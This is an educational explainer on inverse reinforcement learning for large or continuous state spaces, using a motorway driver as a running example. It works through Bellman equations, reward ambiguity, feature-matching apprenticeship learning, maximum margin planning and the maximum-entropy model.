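# Inverse reinforcement learning with large or continuous state spaces

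## What inverse reinforcement learning is and why large state spaces are hard

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, according to how desirable it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects as much of a given reward as possible, whereas IRL takes recorded behaviour, such as an hour of someone's driving, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

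Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms for it. Economists had been working on a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences from sequences of their decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) finds that the two fields arrived at similar mathematics independently. The uses listed in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) include teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights, predicting taxi routes and anticipating how pedestrians will move.

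### A driver as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential choice. In an MDP of motorway driving, the state s could consist of four numbers: the driver's speed, her position across the lanes, the gap to the car ahead, and the rate at which that gap is closing. She has five actions, a: accelerate, hold her speed, brake, move left or move right. Her action doesn't fully determine the next state, since the car ahead may brake, so the model gives each possible next state s' a transition probability P(s'|s,a), which depends only on the present state and action. The MDP also includes a reward R(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

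The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With one step per second and γ = 0.9, a collision ten seconds from now counts about a third as much as a collision now.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the driver's action in every state, or the probability of each action. Its value function is the total discounted reward she can expect if she starts in state s and keeps to the policy:

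V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

An optimal policy makes this as large as possible in every state. Its value function, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s') ], where the sum runs over all next states s'.

The quantity in square brackets is Q*(s,a), the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The equation sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the driver reaches next. Suppose she comes up behind a slow lorry. If she dislikes changing lanes, pulling out lowers her immediate reward, but it leads to states in which she can travel faster, and the V* term includes that later gain in the value of pulling out.

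The forward problem is to find the best policy for a given reward. The simplest method starts with any guess for V, uses it to compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every state, takes the results as the new guess, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on V*, though slowly when γ is close to 1.

### From behaviour back to a reward

In the inverse problem, the states, actions and discount factor are known, and usually the transition probabilities too, but the reward is unknown. The learner instead has a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that best explains these demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward,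 and she may not succeed.

Driving shows why it can be useful to infer a reward function from behaviour instead of specifying it directly. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. An engineer writing the reward would have to put an exact weight on each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify those weights. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

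A more direct approach is to copy the driver without inferring rewards. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded state and action as a labelled example and fits a policy by supervised learning, much as one would train a classifier on labelled photographs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the difference between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as that between learning how an expert acts and learning why. Cloning doesn't require knowing transition probabilities or solving a forward problem, and training is usually much faster than trial-and-error learning.

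The argument for learning a reward instead of copying a policy is that the reward still applies after changes that make the copied policy fail. If it starts to rain and braking distances grow, a policy cloned from dry-road driving still brakes at the dry-road distance. The driver's dislike of hitting the car ahead does not change, so solving the forward problem again with wet-road transition probabilities yields earlier braking. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, make the same point about small changes in transition noise. Abbeel and Ng go further and say that the whole of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". These advantages depend on inferring the right reward, which is difficult.

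### Why the answer is never unique

If the reward is zero everywhere, every way of driving earns the same total, so every way is optimal, including the recorded one. The zero reward therefore fits any behaviour and is useless for choosing between braking and accelerating. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

Ruling out the zero reward does not help much, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number and leaves their ranking unchanged. Optimal behaviour can therefore show at most how the driver weighs one thing against another, not the scale of the rewards.

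A less obvious freedom goes by the name of potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s'. The optimal policy stays the same. To see why, let Φ be the driver's speed in metres per second, with γ = 0.9. Speeding up from 25 to 30 now brings a bonus of 0.9 × 30 − 25 = 2, while holding 25 costs 2.5. On paper she has acquired a taste for acceleration. But holding 30 costs her 3 at every later step, and the discounted adjustments add up to −25 whether she speeds up once and stays at 30 or holds 25 for ever. In general, the γΦ(s') from one step cancels the −Φ(s) of the next once discounting is applied, and only −Φ of the starting state is left. Every policy loses that same amount, so their ranking cannot change. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere.

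Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping and positive rescaling are the only such changes that are safe for all transition probabilities. On one particular road, more changes are safe. If the driver never brakes hard with nothing ahead of her, the reward for doing so could be made even lower without changing her behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how ambiguous the reward is, and point out that the ambiguity is harmless when every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended use.

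The choice of reward matters on the wet road. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal under some reward. For the driver's policy, one such reward is 0 for the action she takes in each state and −1 for any other action. This reward only restates her policy. Solving the forward problem again with wet-road probabilities therefore returns the same dry-road policy, so inferring this reward has no advantage over cloning.

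Every IRL method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the rewards that fit, usually called the feasible reward set. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) takes a similar approach, maximising the gap between the expert and a random policy. The maximum-entropy model assumes that the expert takes better trajectories more often but doesn't always take the best. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the most useful reward for a given application may lie outside the feasible set.

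All such principles assume something about how behaviour relates to reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) count this as a separate difficulty in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because the true relationship between what people want and what they do is very complex.

### Where the number of states hurts

When the states fit in a short list, a computer can handle all of this exactly. The motorway driver's four quantities are continuous, so the usual first step is to divide each into bins. With 20 bins each, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 states. Even this grid is coarse. If the gap ranges from 0 to 100 metres, each bin covers 5 metres, about the length of a car.

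If we add a car in each neighbouring lane and describe each by its distance, relative speed and position across the lane, we have ten quantities in total. With 20 bins each, they make 20¹⁰ states, or about 10¹³. Halving the width of the bins multiplies this by about a thousand. In general, N bins in each of d dimensions give N^d states, and Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

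If the reward's form is unrestricted, its table needs a separate entry for every state, and 10¹³ entries at four bytes each fill about 40 terabytes. Sparse data is a bigger problem than storage. An hour of driving recorded ten times a second contains 36,000 states, so the driver visits at most one cell in 280 million. Unless something links neighbouring cells, how she drives at a gap of 42 metres is no direct evidence about the reward at 47 metres. Arora and Doshi note that the expert has to supply more demonstrations as the problem grows to keep the same coverage.

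The optimality conditions grow as well. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives them from the Bellman equation for a reward that depends only on the state. The driver's choice π(s) is optimal if no other action leads to better prospects:

Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) V^π(s') ≥ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s'), for every state s and every action a.

R(s) drops out because it is the same on both sides, but it still affects V^π, which is a linear function of the rewards: V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where R lists the rewards of all states, P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the driver's policy and I is the identity matrix. The conditions are therefore linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. (A reward of zero in every state satisfies them all, since 0 ≥ 0.) Ng and Russell could solve them with linear programming, a standard and efficient technique. But there is one inequality for each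 state and each alternative action. With five actions, the single-car model has 640,000 inequalities, and since the reward in one state can affect the value of any other, each may involve all 160,000 unknowns, for a total of about 10¹¹ coefficients. The three-car model has about 4 × 10¹³ inequalities in 10¹³ unknowns.

Many later methods search for a reward by trial and error instead of writing the inequalities down. In the common template given by Arora and Doshi, the method guesses a reward, solves the MDP for it, compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations and adjusts the reward, repeating until the behaviour and the demonstrations are close enough. The forward problem must therefore be solved again for each new reward. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of the Bellman equation takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states.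 Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, needs only a few rounds, but each takes on the order of |S|³ operations.

Those figures allow any state to follow any other, but a car cannot move between arbitrary states in one step. Suppose that only 50 states can follow each action, which is a low figure for the larger model. One sweep over 160,000 states then involves 40 million terms, and a machine that processes a billion terms a second finishes it in 0.04 seconds. At ten steps a second, a sensible γ is 0.99, and cutting the error a thousandfold takes nearly 700 sweeps, or half a minute. On the three-car grid, a single sweep takes a month and the whole calculation takes more than fifty years for one candidate reward, and a search may try dozens or hundreds. A machine a thousand times faster would cut the fifty years to three weeks, but adding a fourth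 car would multiply the time by 8,000.

Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, for MDPs with continuous states, the computation needed in the worst case to find the value function to a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, whatever the algorithm. A practical method therefore has to exploit structure that the worst case lacks.

Researchers have several ways to handle large state spaces. They can represent the reward as a neural network or as a weighted sum of a few measured features, which Ng and Russell proposed in 2000 for state spaces that may be infinite. They can also replace the table of values with a formula that has a limited number of parameters. Some methods sample trajectories instead of computing an exact sum over all of them, and others examine only the trajectories close to each demonstration. Still others recover a reward without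 solving the control problem again at every step.

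## Rewards as weighted sums of features

A reward table for the three-car motorway model has about 10¹³ entries, yet a driver can hardly have 10¹³ separate opinions about traffic. Much of what she cares about may come down to a few measurable things, such as her speed, the gap ahead and the lane she is in. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell therefore wrote the reward as a weighted sum:

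R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s).

Each feature φ_i is a known function that maps a state to a number, so the learner only has to find the d weights α_i. These functions are defined at every point of a continuous state space. The same weights apply across neighbouring states, so a weight on the gap ahead that the learner infers from driving with a 42-metre gap also applies at 47 metres.

The reward must be linear in the weights, but the features can be nonlinear functions of the state, such as the square of the speed or a number that is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. Abbeel and Ng point out that using a separate feature for every state and action would make the reward an unrestricted table again. Choosing the features is the hard part. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what people optimise when they ride a bicycle. Most riders could not say, though they can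 easily demonstrate riding. A linear reward requires at least a list of candidate features, and the learner can give weight only to features on that list.

### A linear program over sampled states

If the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value of any fixed policy, because expectations and discounted sums are themselves linear:

V^π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) ] = Σ α_i E[ Σ γ^t φ_i(s_t) ] = Σ α_i V_i^π(s).

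Here V_i^π is the value that the driver's policy would have if feature i were the whole reward. It does not depend on the weights, so a learner that knows her policy can estimate every V_i^π before searching for a reward, for instance by simulating the policy many times and averaging each feature's discounted total.

Substituting this weighted sum into the optimality condition for the driver's action π(s) gives

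Σ α_i D_i(s,a) ≥ 0, with D_i(s,a) = E[V_i^π(s') | s, π(s)] − E[V_i^π(s') | s, a].

D_i(s,a) is how much more of feature i the expert can expect after her own action in state s than after action a. The learner can compute these numbers in advance, so only the weights are unknown. With ten features there are ten weights to find, however many states the road has.

A continuous state space still produces infinitely many inequalities, so Ng and Russell imposed them only at a finite sample of states, S₀.

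Restricting the reward to a few features causes another difficulty, which is that perhaps no useful combination of them makes the driver's behaviour exactly optimal. Suppose that speed is the only feature. A positive weight cannot explain why she slows down for a bend, and a negative weight cannot explain why she speeds up after it. If the learner has to satisfy every inequality, only a weight of zero is left, and that is the degenerate reward the method was meant to avoid. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations at a price. Their program is to choose the weights that

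maximise Σ over s in S₀ of min over a ≠ π(s) of p( Σ α_i D_i(s,a) ), with every |α_i| ≤ 1,

where p(x) = x if x is positive or zero, and p(x) = 2x if x is negative. The minimum picks out the driver's closest competitor in each state, so the program favours rewards under which her action beats the second-best one clearly. A violation counts twice as much as an equally large success. The factor of 2 is a heuristic. The limits on the weights are necessary because the objective could otherwise grow without end as the weights grew.

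A standard method replaces the minimum and the function p with linear constraints. Since p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, the learner introduces one new variable z for each sampled state, requires z ≤ x and z ≤ 2x for every alternative action, and maximises the sum of the z's. A thousand sampled states and four alternative actions give 8,000 inequalities, which is a small linear program. The number is the same for the three-car model as for the single-car one. The sample cannot show how well the reward performs at states outside it. Ng and Russell gave no bound on that, though later linear programs for continuous spaces come with guarantees.

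### Learning from recordings alone

This program requires the driver's action in every sampled state, and a recording shows her actions only in the states she happened to meet. Ng and Russell had a further algorithm for this more realistic case. It compares whole policies from a common starting state s₀ instead of comparing single actions. The loop, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out step by step, begins with a random policy. The learner averages each feature's discounted total over the expert's recordings, and does the same for simulated runs of the random policy. It then chooses weights that maximise

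Σ over j of p( V^E(s₀) − V^j(s₀) ),

where V^E is the estimated value of the expert's behaviour and V^j that of the j-th policy found so far. Next it solves the forward problem for the resulting reward, adds the new policy to the set, and repeats.

The expert is now compared with these new policies instead of with alternative actions. If the first weights favour speed alone, the best policy for them may drive into the back of a lorry. In the next round, the weights must also give the expert a higher total reward than that policy, for example by penalising collisions.

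Ng and Russell tested the linear program on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth in a valley to climb out of it. The state has two continuous parts, position and velocity. The true reward was −1 for every step until the car reached the top. Ng and Russell restricted the candidate rewards to functions of position, built from 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped curves, and the program correctly returned a nearly constant negative reward. They then changed the true reward to 1 for positions between −0.72 and −0.32, around the bottom of the valley, and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The program located the region of higher reward correctly, but it also produced a spurious feature at the right-hand end, where behaviour contains little information about reward because a car that starts too close to the edge leaves the valley whatever it does.

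The recordings-only algorithm was tested on a square with sides of length 1. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in one of the four compass directions, and random noise of up to 0.1 then shifted each coordinate. The reward was 1 in the corner where both coordinates exceed 0.8, and γ was 0.9. With a 15 × 15 array of bell-shaped features and 5,000 simulated trajectories of 30 steps for each policy, the algorithm settled on good solutions after about 15 rounds. The best policy for the inferred reward typically differed from the optimal policy for the true reward on 3% to 10% of the square. Simulations showed no significant difference in the true reward the two policies collected.

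These results show that the method can handle continuous states, but both problems have only two dimensions, where evenly spaced features work well. The same spacing in the ten dimensions of the three-car model would require 15¹⁰ features, or nearly 600 billion, so the curse of dimensionality returns unless someone who understands driving chooses a small set of features.

### Matching feature expectations

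Abbeel and Ng kept the loop but changed its goal. Their learner must perform about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, but it doesn't have to recover that reward.

They assume that the true reward is w*·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k features between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the unknown weights w* add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of those features that it collects on average:

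μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are a list of k numbers, each the expected discounted total of one feature. The policy's value is w*·μ(π), where w* holds the true reward weights. For a yes-or-no feature, such as being in the right-hand lane, multiplying the total by 1 − γ gives a share of time, weighted toward early moments. The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted totals over the expert's recorded trajectories.

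If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of μ_E, then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and because w* has length at most 1. Two drivers who spend the same share of time in each lane, at each following distance and in collisions earn the same total under any weights on those features. The learner does not need to know which weights are the true ones.

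Abbeel and Ng gave two ways of getting close to μ_E. In the max-margin version, the learner looks for weights w of length at most 1, and for the largest margin t, such that

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(j) + t for every policy j found so far.

The algorithm solves the forward problem for the reward w·φ, adds the resulting policy to the set, and stops when t is at most ε. The limit on the length of w makes finding w a quadratic program instead of a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, does the same calculation to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap, though here one group contains only the expert.

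Once the margin is that small, the expert beats the learner's best policy by at most ε under any weights of length at most 1. So at least one policy is nearly as good as hers under the true reward, but the learner cannot tell which one. A designer can look through the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can choose a policy at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to μ_E. A mixture of at most k + 1 policies is always enough. The mixture matches the expert on average over many trips, but it may include some trips that she would never make.

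The projection version does without the quadratic program. It keeps a single running point, μ̄, which always corresponds to some mixture of the policies so far. After each new policy with feature expectations μ(i), it moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ(i):

μ̄_new = μ̄ + c (μ(i) − μ̄), with c = (μ(i) − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ(i) − μ̄‖².

The next weights are simply μ_E − μ̄_new.

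A driving task might have two features, being in the right-hand lane and following too closely, with expectations expressed as shares of time. The expert keeps right 80% of the time and tailgates 10% of the time, so her feature expectations are μ_E = (0.8, 0.1). The learner's random first policy has μ(0) = (0.2, 0.5). The difference, μ_E − μ(0), is (0.6, −0.4), with length √0.52 ≈ 0.72. It is also the first guess at the weights, which reward keeping right and penalize tailgating.

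Suppose that the best policy for that reward has μ(1) = (0.9, 0.2). The step from μ(0) to μ(1) is (0.7, −0.3), so

c = (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93.

The new point is (0.2, 0.5) + 0.93 × (0.7, −0.3) ≈ (0.85, 0.22). The learner can reach it by using the new policy on 93% of trips and the random one on the other 7%. Its distance from the expert is 0.13, slightly less than the new policy's 0.14.

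The next weights are about (−0.05, −0.12), so they now penalise keeping right, though the expert may well like the right-hand lane. The weight on that lane has changed sign only because the current mixture spends 85% of its time there and she spends 80%. In this algorithm the weights show which way to correct the policy, and the last set need not resemble her reward.

### What the two theorems guarantee

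Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The proof follows the geometry of the projection step. All feature expectations lie in a k-dimensional box with sides of length 1/(1−γ), and the policy from the forward problem always lies at least as far in the direction of the weights as the expert does. From these two facts it follows that, as long as the distance exceeds ε, each round multiplies it by at most √( k / (k + (1−γ)²ε²) ), which is less than 1.

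Their other theorem concerns the number of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy comes within ε of the expert's performance if it has seen

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. The learner has to estimate only k averages, and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) limits how far each one is likely to stray from its true value.

Neither bound depends on the number of states, so a state space can grow from 160,000 cells to 10¹³, or become continuous, without requiring more rounds or demonstrations, as long as the features stay the same. The bounds are loose, however. With 15 features, an allowed error of 0.1 after multiplying by 1 − γ, and a 5% risk of failure, the second formula gives about 19,000 trajectories, and the proof of the first theorem gives a limit of about 11,000 rounds.

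Abbeel and Ng say that the guarantee covers the learner's performance but not whether it recovers the true reward. If no weighted sum of the features equals the true reward, performance can fall short by an additional amount proportional to the largest difference in any state between the true reward and the closest weighted sum. For example, if the expert cares about cyclists but no feature measures the distance to a cyclist, the learner can match all the expert's feature expectations exactly and still pass cyclists too closely.

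Both theorems also assume that an algorithm solves the forward problem in every round. Abbeel and Ng assume an exact solution for simplicity, but they state that approximate solutions cause no special difficulty. The time needed to find a solution can still depend on the number of states.

### A grid and a motorway

Abbeel and Ng first tried the method on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, which has 16,384 states. They divided it into 64 blocks of 16 × 16 cells, with one feature for each block, and gave a few randomly chosen blocks a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves went in a random direction. The two versions of the method converged at similar rates, with the projection version slightly faster.

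Abbeel and Ng also compared their method, which they call apprenticeship learning, with simpler ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any cell she had visited in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. Two others used a single rule for each block, based on how often she had chosen each action there. The block rules never matched her performance, since the best move differs from cell to cell within a block. Copying her cell by cell required far more demonstrations than apprenticeship learning did. Apprenticeship learning came close to her performance after only a few trajectories, and after fewer still when it was given the locations of the blocks with rewards. The comparison favours their method, because the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features it used.

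The motorway simulator was closer to a real task. The car travelled at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so the only decision was where to steer. Three actions steered it into one of the lanes, and two took it off the road on the left or the right. Sometimes leaving the road was the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described its distance to the closest car in its lane.

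One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, which gave 1,200 recorded states per style. In the "nice" style, he avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. In the "nasty" style, he hit as many cars as possible. In "right lane nice", he stayed in the right-hand lane and left the road to avoid cars, and in "right lane nasty", he drove beside the road and came back to hit them. In the last style, he stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. The researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style and then chose a policy by inspection.

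| Style | Time in collision, demonstration | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two rows are the most informative because both drivers spent 6% of their time in collisions, one on purpose and the other out of indifference. The first driver's collision weight is the largest reported for that driver, while the second's is about a hundredth the size of the lane weights. Weights can be compared only within a driving style, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. The learned policies matched the demonstrations less closely elsewhere. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learned policy.

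Abbeel and Ng report that the learned policies reproduced every style qualitatively. They could not compare scores because nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles. They discretized the simulator's states and solved the forward problem on the resulting finite set in each round. This set was manageable because the speed was fixed and only one car was relevant. If the features stayed the same, adding the cars in the neighbouring lanes would not change the bounds on rounds and demonstrations, but the forward problem would grow as it did in the three-car model.

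### Faster planners for the forward problem

One response is to work on problems for which a fast planner already exists. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) addressed how to teach outdoor robots which ground to cross. The states were map cells, the features described each cell's terrain, and an expert drew example paths. A* search, a standard shortest-path algorithm, could solve the forward problem quickly on such a map. The method requires the expert's path to beat every other path by a margin, which is larger for paths that differ more from the expert's. To find the path that most seriously violates this requirement, the learner temporarily adds a bonus to cells away from the expert's path and runs the planner. It then raises the weights on features of the expert's path and lowers the weights on features of the planner's path. Each update therefore needs one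 run of the planner on each map and no large quadratic program. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's method, this one learns from several maps with different starts and destinations, and it is meant to work on new maps.

Ratliff and colleagues showed the learner a single path along a road in a satellite image, and it then planned paths that followed roads in another part of the image. When the example path stayed under trees instead, so did the planned paths. On a second map, made from a helicopter's laser scans, the planned paths avoided buildings and grass as the expert had. A classifier that predicted the expert's next move from local features was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its complete paths were poor. Costs that a trainer assigned by hand to sample regions also produced worse paths than the learned costs, even though the trainer had already seen the learned cost maps. The method still needed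 someone to supply the terrain features. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended it with simple classifiers that create new features during training, and applied it to robot navigation and legged locomotion. Both methods depend on a fast planner, which is easier to provide for a two-dimensional map than for the ten-dimensional model of three cars on a motorway.

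### Estimating feature expectations from little data

A method that compares feature totals also needs a good estimate of the expert's totals, which a few demonstrations may not provide. Boularias and Chaib-draa (2010), in *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, tested maximum margin planning on small grids with ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. Moves failed 10% of the time, so chance had a large influence on where the expert went. On a 16 × 16 grid with 16 features, the expert earned an average reward of 0.467 per step and the learner earned nothing. This is partly because the demonstrations stop after a fixed time, while the learner's own totals have no time limit. Averaging the demonstrations also doesn't use the transition probabilities, which the learner already knows.

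Their remedy was to let the learner complete the expert's policy. The learner copies her action in the states she visited, fills in the best action under the current weights everywhere else, and then calculates the completed policy's feature totals exactly. With this change it earned 0.468. The remedy assumes that the expert is optimal, doubles the computation, and can get stuck at a local optimum. It also needs features that cover more than one state. On a 24 × 24 grid with a separate feature for each of the 576 cells, the improved learner earned 0.051 against the expert's 0.310, because the recordings contained no information about the cells she had not visited. Simply copying her action from the nearest visited cell earned 0.281 there. That rule did badly on Boularias and Chaib-draa's simulated racetracks, however, where neighbouring states can require quite different actions. The completed-policy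 method came close to the expert on both tracks.

The learner's own feature expectations are expensive for a different reason, since they change with every new policy. Successor features offer a way to keep track of them. The successor features ψ^π(s,a) are the discounted feature totals that a policy collects after taking action a in state s. They obey a version of the Bellman equation with the list of features in place of the reward:

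ψ^π(s,a) = φ(s) + γ E[ ψ^π(s',a') ].

A neural network can learn ψ from individual transitions, without a table of states, by adjusting its output for one state towards that state's features plus γ times its output for the next. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) builds a complete method on this. The learner uses the difference between the expert's feature totals and its own as the weights, as in the first round of the projection algorithm. Multiplying ψ by those weights gives the value of each action. The learner uses these values to improve its policy by a small step, then updates all the estimates. It never fully solves a forward problem for a fixed reward.

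The features come from a neural network too. Jain and colleagues tried several ways of training it, and the best was to make the features useful for predicting the next state. Because these features describe states and not actions, the learner needs only the states the expert passed through, so in principle it could learn from video. On ten simulated control tasks, including running and walking robots, it learned from a single demonstration by a trained program and scored 16% higher on average than competing methods. Those included behaviour cloning, which also used the expert's actions, and adversarial methods, which train a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Each run took a million steps of simulated practice and about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

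The weaknesses of linear rewards remain in a new form. Jain and colleagues could not ensure that the learned features are rich enough to express the expert's reward, and rely on experiments to suggest that they are. The learner must still find good behaviour by exploring. As its feature totals approach the expert's, the difference that served as its reward shrinks towards zero. This leaves a policy but no lasting reward function to optimise again when conditions change, such as when the road is wet.

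## The maximum-entropy model and its use on large road networks

Two taxi drivers making the same trip may take different streets, and one driver may vary her route from day to day. Maximum margin planning handles such variation poorly, because no reward can make two different paths each better than every alternative. Abbeel and Ng's method can match the average of inconsistent behaviour, but only by mixing several policies, and many mixtures match it equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the mixtures with a single probabilistic model, in which a driver usually takes good routes, sometimes worse ones and rarely terrible ones.

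### A probability for every route

Let τ be a trajectory, here a route from a start to a destination. Its feature counts, f(τ), are the totals of each feature along the way, such as minutes driven, miles of motorway and number of left turns. With weights w, the total reward of the route is w·f(τ). Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the drivers' average feature counts, f_E. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy,

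H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ),

which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A less even distribution would favour some routes for reasons that the features do not supply.

To find this distribution, attach a multiplier w_i to each feature count that has to match, and a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives −log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0, and therefore

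P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ)) over all routes τ.

The multipliers are the reward weights. Z(w) is the partition function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e (about 2.7). Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the model can treat poor choices as random mistakes, so it can account for demonstrations that no useful reward would make optimal.

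Suppose that two routes join a start and a destination, one of 10 minutes and one of 12, and that time is the only feature. With a weight of −0.5 per minute, the rewards are −5 and −6, and the probability of the shorter route is

e^−5 / (e^−5 + e^−6) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73.

The model predicts a 73/27 split. If the recorded drivers split 90/10 instead, the odds of 9 to 1 must equal e^(−2w), because the routes differ by two minutes. The weight w is then −½ log 9, or about −1.10 per minute.

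Perfectly optimal drivers would all take the faster route under either weight, so their choices could not determine the scale of the reward. In the maximum-entropy model, the share of drivers on the slower route does determine the scale, but only relative to an assumed amount of randomness. Drivers who cared twice as much about time but chose twice as erratically would split between the routes in the same proportions.

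### The gradient and the soft Bellman equation

The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. The log-probability of one route is w·f(τ) − log Z(w), and the derivative of log Z(w) is

(1/Z) Σ f(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) = Σ P(τ) f(τ),

which is the model's own average feature count. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

f_E − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the drivers' feature counts minus the model's. In the two-route example, the recorded drivers average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2 minutes, while the model with a weight of −0.5 averages 10.54. The gradient is −0.34, so the next step makes the weight on minutes more negative. At −1.10 both averages are 10.2 and the gradient is zero. By Abbeel and Ng's argument, the model then earns the same expected reward as the drivers, whatever weights they really have on those features. (If every recorded driver took the shorter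 route, no finite weight would reproduce the average of exactly 10 minutes, and the weight would keep falling unless the learner penalised large weights.)

When each action has a certain outcome, the log-likelihood has no false peaks, so steps along the gradient lead to the best weights. The difficulty lies in computing the model's feature counts, because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them with a recursion that works backwards from the destination, where V = 0:

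Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + V(s'), and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), where the sum runs over the actions a available in s.

Here s is a road segment and s' is the segment that turn a leads to. This is the undiscounted Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. That logarithm is never smaller than the largest Q(s,a) and is close to it when one action is far better than the rest, so researchers call this a soft Bellman equation. In the example, V at the start is log(e^−5 + e^−6) ≈ −4.69, slightly above the best route's value of −5.

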